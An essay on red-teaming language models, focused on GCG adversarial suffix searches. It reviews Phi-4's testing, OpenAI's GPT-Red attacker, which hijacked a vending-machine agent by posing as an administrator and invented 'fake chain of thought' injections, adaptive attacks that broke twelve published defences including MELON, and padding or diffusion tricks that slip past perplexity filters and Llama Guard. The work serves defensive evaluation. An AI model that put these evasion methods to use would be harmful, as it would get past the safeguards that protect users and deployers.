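Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, came out on 12 December 2024. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week exercise in which the AI Red Team tried jailbreaks, encodings and multi-turn attacks. The team found several risky behaviours, which further safety training addressed, but judged the model's defences against deliberate attacks strong. In Microsoft's automated jailbreak benchmark, GPT-4o holds simulated conversations with a model and scores the replies. It scored 7.3% of samples from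 Phi-4 as harmful to some degree, compared with 11.1% for phi-3-medium.

The report describes the GCG test in one sentence. The AI Red Team generated suffixes on phi-3-medium, and the suffixes did not transfer to Phi-4. Abdin and colleagues don't say how many suffixes or requests were used or how long the search ran. They also don't say whether the suffixes worked on phi-3-medium, and if they didn't, the test shows almost nothing about Phi-4.

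Phi-4 closely follows phi-3-medium's design and has the same number of parameters, which favors using phi-3-medium as a surrogate, but Phi-4's different tokenizer made attacks less likely to transfer. Microsoft had changed the tokenizer so that Phi-4 would handle more languages better.

The obvious next test was a search on Phi-4 itself, but the report doesn't mention one. Microsoft had the weights and was about to publish them, after which anyone with a suitable GPU could run that search. The AI Red Team had already run one on phi-3-medium, which is the same size as Phi-4, so the amount of computation can't have been the obstacle.

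It would also have used very little compute compared with training the model. According to Microsoft Research's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024), training took 21 days on 1,920 H100 GPUs, or about 970,000 GPU-hours. The earlier example of 150 searches on a model of this size needs about 380 GPU-hours on slower A100s, even without probe sampling. Eight A100s would finish in two days, well within a two-week exercise.

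The reason may have been organisational. The models that the AI Red Team tests are typically hosted on a cloud endpoint, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, and an ordinary endpoint returns text but not the gradients that the search needs. If the team could reach Phi-4 only through an endpoint, somebody else at Microsoft would have had to run the search. This is a guess, but other companies with separate red teams could easily have the same problem. The simplest solution is to give the red team the weights as well as the endpoint.

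The Phi-4 model card makes the test sound stronger than it was. It lists "adversarial suffix attacks" among the techniques the AI Red Team tried before release and refers readers to the technical report for details. Someone who read only the card could reasonably conclude that Microsoft had run a suffix search on the model. The card also doesn't contain the words "GCG" or "PyRIT", so searching model cards for those names would miss this use.

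### Microsoft's case for simpler attacks

The AI Red Team doesn't prioritize gradient attacks. By October 2024, it had tested more than 100 AI products, and one of its main lessons was that testers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. In its experience, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better.

Part of the team's argument is that gradient attacks need a lot of computation and usually white-box access. The team also points out that the most effective attacks often exploit several weaknesses in a product at once. In one operation, the testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions, then used another injection to generate a script that called those functions. They ran the script to extract private user data.

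Another operation tested a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused harmful requests when the testers typed them, but it often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. A GCG search on the text input would have missed this weakness.

The AI Red Team also considers what real attackers do. It cites a 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. The team adds that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on internet forums much more widely than GCG suffixes do, despite the attention researchers have given GCG.

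This is a strong argument for trying simple attacks first, but a weaker one for stopping there, because the evidence is a set of case studies. They don't give success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same systems, so they can't show what a gradient search would have added. Hofer and colleagues compared the two approaches directly and found that TAP, with the help of a stronger model, did better than GCG, which mostly supports Microsoft's argument.

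### Why run gradient attacks on published weights?

Most of Microsoft's objections no longer hold once a developer publishes the weights. Attackers then have full access, and at the rates and prices used earlier, a full search for one request on a seven-billion-parameter model would cost them less than $3. The developer also can't take the weights back. A company that serves its model over the internet can add a filter the day after somebody finds a working suffix, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using the vulnerable version indefinitely.

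A good objection to this is that an attacker who runs the model on their own machine doesn't need GCG. They can prefill the reply, as Struppek and colleagues did, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. If those methods already work, a developer gains little by showing that a suffix works too.

GCG matters more for the products that other companies build on the published model. Customers of these products can usually only send text, so they can't prefill a reply or retrain the model. But they can download the original weights, use them to make a suffix, and paste it into the product. The results of Tan, Wen and colleagues suggest that a developer that publishes weights gives attackers a good surrogate for every product built on them. Running a live search before release is the most direct way to find out how useful that surrogate will be.

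Microsoft's AI Red Team argues that no system is perfectly secure, so developers should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. It says expensive attacks are rare because most models are still cheap to jailbreak. If break-fix cycles gradually eliminate the cheap attacks, some attackers will presumably turn to the next cheapest. A GCG test gives the developer an estimate of what that would cost the attackers.

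A sensible order is to try plain requests and readable jailbreaks first, fix the failures they reveal, and then run the GCG search only on requests the model still refuses, which reduces computation.

### GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker

Some large laboratories now train models against attacks throughout development instead of only testing them at the end. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, citing work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer collects malicious inputs from human testers, other language models or real attacks, and rewards the model for resisting them. These collections are limited, so a model can learn to resist the attacks in them and remain vulnerable to new ones.

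OpenAI's answer was to train a model, GPT-Red, to invent attacks. The company started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it spends on the reinforcement learning for one of its main models (the stage in which a model learns from rewards). Attacker and defenders trained together, which the researchers call self-play. One round went roughly like this:

1. The program picked a task, a defending model, and a place where an attacker could plausibly plant text, such as a search result or an email.
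2. It gave GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the defender leak a password.
3. GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, read the result and revised it, as often as its limits allowed.
4. The program checked that the final attack obeyed the rules, put it in place, and let the defender carry on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack succeeded. The defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the task.

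As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. It tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when trained against only one defender, but with nine it learned to look for the weaknesses of each. An attack made for one defender often failed on another.

GPT-Red's access to the defender is between white-box and black-box. It can't see the defender's weights or gradients, and Wallace and colleagues call its access black-box. But after a query it often gets the probabilities the defender gave to each token and the defender's full record of what it did, which is much more than an ordinary customer would see.

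#### What GPT-Red found

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human competitors on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did, and also beat GPT-5.5, which had the same tools. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-Red was also tested on a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used made-up message data to pose as a trusted administrator.

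GPT-Red found an attack called the "fake chain of thought", in which the planted text imitates the reasoning that a reasoning model writes before it answers. The target model then treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

On the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, but OpenAI used the same attacker to train the model and to test it, so GPT-5.6 had probably seen many similar attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, but those attacks were fixed in advance and nobody adjusted them to the new model. On other sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, including some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged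 from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved.

None of these figures measures how well GPT-5.6 would resist a GCG search. GPT-Red mostly makes prompt injections in readable language, and OpenAI has trained it less on jailbreaks meant to elicit harmful answers. Wallace and colleagues describe suffix optimisation as "distinct and complementary" to their method, but object that it often needs white-box access and many queries, and that the results transfer poorly. The need for white-box access isn't a problem when OpenAI tests its own models, since it has the weights. But GPT-Red is clearly a better source of training data, because it produces many kinds of attack that a real attacker might try.

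Outsiders can't repeat these tests with GPT-Red. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has decided not to release the model because the company considers it too dangerous to share. A customer who wants an independent check has to use other tools. One of them, promptfoo, now also belongs to OpenAI, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

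### What published guides advise

Most companies that use these tools build products on other people's models, and several organisations have written advice for them. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

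A GCG search would belong to the exploitation phase, but much of its value depends on the other phases. During planning, the team has to decide whether to assume the attacker has the model's weights. Remediation should include another search on the repaired model. OWASP separately advises companies to make risk assessment part of deployment instead of leaving it until after launch.

*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends running PyRIT as an automatic check whenever developers retrain or update a model. PyRIT has no ready-made connection to the systems that run such checks, but developers can connect it with a standard Python script. For GCG, the regression tests with stored suffixes described earlier suit this schedule, while a live search makes more sense at a few fixed points before release.

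The Cloud Security Alliance also found that PyRIT needs an expert to set the goals, choose the models that write and score the attacks, and investigate the results. Its biggest weakness is in testing agents, because it checks the text that a model returns but can't detect whether an agent actually sent an email or moved money. A team that tests an agent with GCG injections therefore also needs the records from the agent's tools.

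The results of an automatic check also depend on the version of the testing tool. According to Agent Security Index, PyRIT had a new release in September 2026 and garak had one in October. If a company updates the tool between tests, a change in the success rate may come from the tool rather than the model. It's safer to test all the release candidates with the same version.

Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, publishes advice on garak. Its *Building trust through AI red teaming* recommends a sequence of adversarial tests before deployment, filters while the product is running, and continuous measurement afterwards. The company's beginner's guide, *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), instead imagines a team that has already shipped an internal chatbot, built on an open-weight model, when the security department asks whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it.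 The team wants to test it immediately on hardware it already owns.

That team could realistically run a garak scan with stored prompts, and finding a problem late is better than missing it. A live GCG search on 50 requests is less realistic, but the team has the model's weights, so it could start with a handful.

Red Hat's standard set-up can't run garak's live GCG probe. The sample configuration in Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* gives garak only a model's web address and an access key, which is black-box access even if the company keeps the weights on its own servers. A company with an open-weight model should set up a separate job for the probe; otherwise, it will test its own model without using the weights.

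### Agents that choose the attacks

Tools such as Dreadnode's agent try to remove the need for an expert by choosing the attacks, writing and running the script, and summarising the results. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report that the agent can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of rewriting a prompt and 130 scorers. They say it reduces weeks of work to hours, but this is a vendor's estimate, since Dreadnode sells the platform the agent runs on.

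The main example is a test of Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The agent's attacks succeeded about 85% of the time, mostly using TAP and rewritten prompts, without any hand-written code. In the most serious case, the prompt got the model to act as a "safety researcher". The result supports Microsoft's argument that simple attacks are often enough. If readable prompts break a model this often, its developer has many problems to fix before a gradient search is worth running.

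GCG is still missing from the attacks that Dheekonda and colleagues list for the agent, although Dreadnode's separate reference guide includes it. The only suffix methods on their list work without gradients. The agent recommends TAP or PAIR for an unfamiliar model, and Crescendo or another multi-turn attack for one that resists single messages. These choices are sensible for a commercial service but less complete for a developer with the weights, who could run every attack the agent suggests and still not know whether a gradient search would break the model.

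This matters most when the agent finds nothing. A tester who configures PyRIT or garak by hand has to decide which attacks to leave out, but a tester using an agent may see only a summary in which the model resisted all attempts. Dreadnode's agent saves its work as ordinary Python scripts, so the tester can check what it ran.

The scripts also help developers compare release candidates. An agent adapts as it works, so it may use TAP on one version of a model and Crescendo on the next. If the success rate falls from 40% to 20%, the model may have improved, or the agent may have picked a worse attack. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by letting the agent explore one version freely, saving the scripts that worked, and running them on every later version. Before release, the developer should let the agent explore again, because a model that has learned to resist the saved attacks may still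 fail against new ones.

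## What does it show when a model withstands the attack?

A successful GCG attack proves that the model has a weakness if a person has confirmed that the reply is harmful and that the model refuses the same request without the suffix. A failed attack proves much less, because the model may be robust or the search may have missed a suffix that works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues write in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

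How much a failure tells the tester depends on how good the search was. Suppose the tester thinks beforehand that a working suffix exists with a probability of 80%, and let $s$ be the chance that the search finds one if it does. After a failed search, the probability that a working suffix exists is

$$\frac{0.8\,(1-s)}{0.8\,(1-s)+0.2}.$$

If a tester thinks a model has an 80% chance of being weak, how far a failed attack should lower that probability depends on $s$, the chance that the same search would succeed against a weak model. If $s$ is 10%, the probability drops only to 78%. It drops to 67% if $s$ is 50%, and to 17% if $s$ is 95%. The tester therefore needs some idea of $s$ to learn from the failure.

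### Other explanations for a failure

| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The search stopped too early | See whether the loss was still falling at the end, then run the failed requests for longer |
| The search got stuck, or was unlucky | Repeat it with several seeds and another starting string |
| The template or system prompt was wrong | Compare the tokens the search used with those the product sends |
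| The target string was a poor choice | Prefill the reply with it and see whether the model goes on to comply |
| The attack code has a fault | Run the same script on a model known to be weak |
| The model's number format makes the gradient less accurate | Search on the full-precision weights |
| The defence blocks the search but not other attacks | Try attacks that don't use gradients, and suffixes made on the undefended model |
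| The scorer missed a success | Read a sample of the replies it counted as failures |

Of these checks, the loss curve takes the least effort, but it's easy to misread. Kim and colleagues tested a model forbidden to write the word "purple" and found that a suffix with a loss of 0.5 typically made it write the word every time. Training the model on more examples made the loss fall more slowly, but a longer search still got the model to write the word.

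A loss low enough for an attack to succeed in one test may be too high in another. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Llama-3-8B to compare it with their own attack. GCG's lowest loss averaged 0.288, well under 0.5, yet none of the 48 attacks succeeded. The length of the target string probably explains this. Kim and colleagues needed only one word, while the usual target restates the whole request. If 0.288 is an average per token, each token has a probability of about 75%, and a model that samples its replies would produce a 15-token target only about 1% of the time.

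A flat curve doesn't settle the matter either, because the search may be stuck at a poor suffix when better ones exist.

#### A weak model as a control

Running the same script on a weak model shows whether the attack works at all. Turbal and colleagues report results for two possible controls, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GCG succeeded on 69% of requests to Qwen and 77% of requests to Mistral. Qwen is the better control because it complied with only 4% of requests without the suffix, while Mistral complied with 52%, which left less room for the suffix to make a difference.

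Turbal and colleagues' code evidently worked, but GCG still scored 0% on Llama-3-8B for a reason that had little to do with the model's safety. To save memory, they had stored every model's weights in a compressed four-bit format. When they ran GCG on the uncompressed Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 25% of requests. They suspect the compression made the gradients less accurate. They also limited each attack to an hour, which may have been too short.

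Running the same attack on a different model as a control can catch a fault in the script, but not a problem that affects only the tested model. A better control is a closely related model in the same number format, such as the tested model before its last round of safety training. A developer that plans to release a compressed model could search for suffixes on the full-precision weights and then try them on the compressed version.

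A control also helps because published results for GCG vary so much. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five papers that report success rates of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests. Differences in set-up probably matter more than the randomness of the search, which they think is the likely cause, because luck in individual searches should mostly average out over 50 or 100 requests. For instance, the 88% is the rate for one suffix shared across requests, and Zou and colleagues got only 56% with a separate suffix for each request.

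A team that gets 24% on a new model therefore can't conclude that the model is safer than Llama-2. To compare the two, the team would also have to run its own version of GCG on Llama-2.

#### Models that resist GCG but not other attacks

A model can also resist GCG and still be easy to break. *Risk Under Pressure* compares Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. The table gives the success rate of three attacks after at most ten steps, averaged over ten seeds. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and the templates are well-known jailbreak prompts.

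| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Jailbreak templates | 86% | 83% |

The two attacks other than GCG break the original model nearly every time, and the results with PAIR suggest that the safety training helped. Someone who ran only GCG would conclude that the original model was fairly robust and that the training had made it less so. *Risk Under Pressure* attributes the difference to the training data, which contained readable attacks but no gibberish.

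However, the GCG figures come from a very short search. It ran ten steps with 128 candidates each, for a total of 1,280 evaluations, or 0.5% of the number in the 2023 search. A full search might well have broken both models.

### How a new search reversed a verdict

The "purple" experiments of Kim and colleagues show how much a test result can change when the tester tunes the attack to the defence. They asked three small models questions such as what colour you get by mixing red and blue. Before the models were trained to avoid the word "purple", they avoided it only 11–15% of the time. After training, they avoided it on every ordinary question, but GCG suffixes made all three say it.

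The researchers then trained the models again, this time with GCG suffixes attached to half of the questions. They tested the retrained models on ten suffixes that the models hadn't seen. The table shows how often each model avoided the word.

| Test | Early Llama model | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Ten unseen suffixes, made before the second training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
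| New suffixes, made on the newly trained model | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% (without the chat template) |

The defence collapsed when Kim and colleagues searched for suffixes on the new version of each model, though the Llama model required a longer search and Vicuna did not. The defence had blocked all ten unseen suffixes, which came from searches on the earlier versions. A team that stopped after those ten would have reported a perfect defence, and its test would have looked careful because none of the suffixes was in the training data.

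Llama-2 is the hardest case to judge. With its chat template in place, GCG and handwritten prompts got no closer than producing the target word in odd capitals, which the scoring rule didn't count. Someone scoring by meaning would probably count that as a success, so Llama-2's apparent robustness depends partly on the scorer.

The second round of training also made the models worse at avoiding the forbidden word in French. When Kim and colleagues asked the questions in French and checked for the word "violet", Vicuna's success rate at avoiding it fell from 99.6% to 24.6%, and the other two models' rates fell by 25 to 30 percentage points. A developer who trains against suffixes and then tests only with suffixes would miss this decline.

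Adapting an attack doesn't always take more computation. In another test, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each question before the model saw it. This destroyed the suffixes, and the models avoided the word almost every time. They then added an instruction to the question, telling the paraphraser to copy the suffix exactly. With the same suffixes, the models now avoided the word only 10%, 18% and 38% of the time.

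The models are old and the rule is artificially simple. But a ban on one word should be much easier to enforce than a ban on harmful help, so the defences' failure is a bad sign.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The same thing happens with defences that researchers have proposed for real use. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 of them. They drew on four kinds of attack:

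- gradient search, for which they used GCG;
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and learns from the results;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks so far;
- a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, usually because they had tested against a fixed list of old attacks or run a standard attack with a small budget. The table shows the best result of the automated attacks on each defence.

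| What the defence does | Defences | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective text to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on the first two, 98% on RPO |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Puts a filter around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% on PIGuard, above 90% on the others |
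| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, 95% on MELON |

The rates aren't comparable between rows, because Nasr and colleagues mostly used each defence's own tests. The meaningful comparison is between each defence's rate and its original result. Meta-SecAlign, for example, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard set and 96% of the adapted ones.

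Attacks on MELON show how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON protects an agent by running it twice, the second time replacing the user's task with a request to summarise whatever the agent has read. If the agent still tries to take the same actions, MELON flags the text as containing an injected instruction. An evolutionary search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacking model a description of MELON, it wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

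People did even better than the algorithms. On a selection of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. The comparison is slightly unfair because hundreds of people had more chances than one algorithm, but real attackers have the same advantage.

Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand, because automated attacks learn to exploit the scorer. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times. That score didn't show a real weakness, because the target model was only echoing a phrase it had just read many times.

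#### How much of this is due to GCG?

The researchers used GCG on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to prevent harmful replies. GCG succeeded against it 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%. They ran GCG as the 2023 paper describes it, so even a standard search can break a published defence.

They chose different attacks for the other 11. They call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", partly because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that work on readable text. Nasr and Carlini helped invent GCG, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint.

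If gradient attacks are unreliable, withstanding one is weak evidence that a model is safe. The paper shows that a defence can look nearly perfect against standard attacks and still fail against an adapted one. It doesn't show that GCG would have failed on the other 11 defences, because the researchers used the attack they expected to work best on each defence and didn't try them all.

### Does GCG make good use of its budget?

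A search can also fail because the algorithm wastes its computation. *Claudini* tests this by giving AI agents the code and results of 33 existing attack methods, including GCG and many of its descendants, and asking them to write a better one. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed an algorithm, ran it, read the result and tried again, for about 100 rounds. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings, to tune each of the 25 best existing methods for 100 trials.

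The agents' practice task was to make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using a 15-token suffix with no other text in the prompt. Because a random string has no meaning to exploit, an algorithm can't benefit from knowledge specific to jailbreaking, such as that "Sure" is a good way to start or that a model tends to continue once it has agreed. A low loss therefore shows that the algorithm is good at optimisation. The researchers then gave each method equal computation and compared them on new random targets across five models, two of which the agents had never used.

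| Method | Average loss | Typical probability of each target token |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 4.43 | 1% |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 4% |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 2.51 | 8% |
| Best algorithms written by an agent | 1.85 | 16% |

(The probabilities assume that the losses are averages per token, as their size suggests.)

Tuning alone made a large difference to GCG, so a failure with the default settings may only mean that the settings were wrong for the model. Llama-2-7B was an exception to the averages. Tuned GCG had the lowest loss of all the methods on that model, 3.05, while the two best agent-written algorithms had 4.17 and 4.49, no better than GCG with its default settings. Since no single method was strongest on every model, it makes sense to try at least two on the model being tested.

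#### The test on Meta-SecAlign

The researchers next tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Each of 50 harmless instructions came with untrusted text containing the injection and a 20-token suffix. The attack succeeded if the model answered "Hacked" instead of following the instruction. Given the same amount of computation, the best algorithms written by agents succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method.

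That leaves nine cases in which the earlier method failed and the new algorithms worked. The model and the budget were the same, so the earlier method's search caused the failures. Before the new algorithms existed, a tester could easily have counted those failures as evidence that Meta-SecAlign's training worked.

The result is weaker evidence about harmful requests, because the test only involved getting a model to write one word. The target loss measures this directly, so the test avoids the usual problem of a model that agrees to a request and then doesn't help. The agents' algorithms also outperformed earlier methods against one of OpenAI's safety classifiers.

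#### Where the gains came from

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings. The algorithm that did best on the practice task was one of 46 variants that differed only in their settings. It merged two of the agent's earlier versions of ADC, a 2024 method that optimises a weighted mix of tokens at each position and gradually narrows it to a single token. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stuck search moving again.

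The agents also depended heavily on earlier work. When Claude started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

The suffix was longer than the target, so GPT-5.5 took the shortcut of putting the target itself into the starting string. This gave a very low loss on random targets, but the method did worse than the tuned earlier methods on Meta-SecAlign.

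*Claudini* argues that any new defence should survive this kind of automated attack before its developers call it robust. That seems fair for a published defence, though a small company may not have the GPUs for it. The researchers have released all the algorithms, so a tester can at least run the best ones without repeating the search that found them.

### Perplexity filters

Some products block GCG suffixes before the model reads them. A perplexity filter does this by measuring how surprising a language model finds the prompt. For a prompt with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, the perplexity is

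$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while a GCG suffix has very high perplexity. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt above a threshold, which the developer sets by looking at harmless prompts.

Turbal and colleagues measured 5,000 real requests from chatbot users and set the threshold so that 90% of harmless requests would pass. This filter cut GCG's success rate from 69% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 77% to 0% on Mistral-7B. But most products couldn't accept rejecting about one harmless request in ten, and a looser threshold might let some suffixes through.

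#### Getting past the filter with ordinary text

The GCG search in that test did not account for the filter, so the 0% applies to an unadapted attack. Kim and colleagues had already found a simple way around such filters, which was to put a passage about a trip to the grocery store, repeated five times, in front of the prompt. Perplexity depends on an average over all the tokens, so a lot of predictable text hides a short stretch of gibberish.

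Suppose a request has 30 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the suffix has 20 tokens with an average loss of 9. The overall average is 5.4 and the perplexity is about 220. Adding 300 tokens of repeated text with an average loss of 0.5 in front lowers the overall average to 1.2 and the perplexity to about 3.3, which is below the request's own perplexity of about 20.

In the "purple" tests, this cut the rate at which the three models avoided the word from 100% to 0%, 7% and 24%. A filter that scored each short stretch of text separately would probably catch the trick.

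#### Greedy Coordinate Diffusion

Such a filter would have more trouble with Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), the attack that Turbal and colleagues developed, because all of its text is fairly natural. It replaces GCG's gradient with suggestions from a diffusion language model, which fills gaps in a text by looking at the words on both sides. The search goes roughly like this:

1. Start with a prompt of 80 blank tokens.
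2. Pick a quarter of the positions at random and have the diffusion model suggest 32 plausible tokens for each.
3. Try a sample of the suggestions, temporarily filling any remaining blanks.
4. Score each version by its target loss plus a penalty for high perplexity, and keep the best.
5. Repeat for up to 800 steps or one hour.

GCD succeeded on 85% of requests to Llama-3-8B, 98% to Qwen2.5-7B, 100% to Mistral-7B and 71% to Llama-3-70B, with or without the perplexity filter. It relied on the penalty to get past the filter. When the researchers removed the penalty, the average perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose from 78 to 949, and only 17% of the attacks both passed the filter and succeeded.

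Meta's Llama Guard classifier also stopped every GCG attack. GCD got past it on 65–98% of requests, but only after the researchers added Llama Guard's verdict to the score.

GCD's lead over GCG in these tests is probably exaggerated. The compressed weights and the time limit hurt GCG, and GCD had an extra stage in which other language models read the replies and chose the best of at least eight prompts. GCD also needs the probabilities that the tested model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. None of this affects the result for the filter, since the same GCD prompts succeeded both with and without it.

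*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* concludes that a dangerous prompt can look completely normal, so filters that detect only odd text aren't enough. When a GCG attack on a product fails, the filter may be the only reason. The tester should run the same suffixes with the filter switched off. If they work, the product's safety depends on a check that attackers know how to avoid.

### Attackers with limited budgets

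Real attackers have limited time and money, so if a model survives the attacks they can carry out, it may not matter that a stronger attack would break it. *Risk Under Pressure* compares this to how security engineers rate a lock or a cipher by the work it takes to break it. Like Microsoft's AI Red Team, it concludes that defenses only need to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

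Nasr and colleagues take the opposite approach. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They accept that security can depend on how much computing power an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. But a defence that a cluster of GPUs can beat in a day doesn't offer that kind of security.

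The argument from cost is sound, but it supports testing cheap attacks more than running GCG on a small budget. An attacker with little money will choose the cheapest attack, which is rarely GCG. In *Risk Under Pressure*, getting Qwen2.5-7B to comply with half of the requests took about 400 trillion operations per request with GCG, 39 trillion with PAIR and 23 trillion with jailbreak templates. If GCG fails on a small budget, the attacker can switch to a template.

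Even GCG's figure of 400 trillion operations is tiny. An A100 can in theory do about 300 trillion operations a second, so GCG's total would take a few seconds in practice. That is also only enough for about two GCG steps, which can change at most two tokens of the suffix. Repeated attempts and a lenient scorer probably account for many of those successes, and differences in compute at this scale wouldn't deter anyone.

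Lack of access is a better reason to think that real attackers won't run GCG than the common objection that they don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which applies a GCG-style attack to a malware detector, answers that objection by noting that attackers could run much the same search with randomly chosen changes. Hofer and colleagues found that this worked at least as well on a language model. But the search still needs the loss, which an attacker who sees only the model's text output doesn't have.

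The malware study also found that testing more candidates per step helps only up to a point. If the same holds for language models, a tester should use any spare computation for more steps or more seeds.

A limited test is informative when its limits match those of a particular attacker. If a company hosts its model, keeps the weights secret and bans accounts that send hundreds of strange prompts, a few dozen transferred suffixes fairly represent what an attacker using GCG could try. The company can also repeat the test when better attacks appear.

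Knowing how an attack's success rate rises with its compute budget is more useful than having a single figure. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) discounts the success rate according to the number of steps the attack needed, which lowered GCG's scores by 7 to 9 percentage points on three families of models. That helps in comparing attacks, but a developer can learn more from the rates after one, ten and a hundred GPU-hours. If the rate is still climbing at a hundred, an attacker with slightly more compute would do better.

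The argument that attackers have limited budgets is weakest for models with public weights, because attackers can wait for computing to get cheaper and algorithms to improve. *Claudini* raised the success rate on Meta-SecAlign from 82% to 100% without using more computation per attack, so an attacker whose budget is too small today may succeed with the same budget next year.
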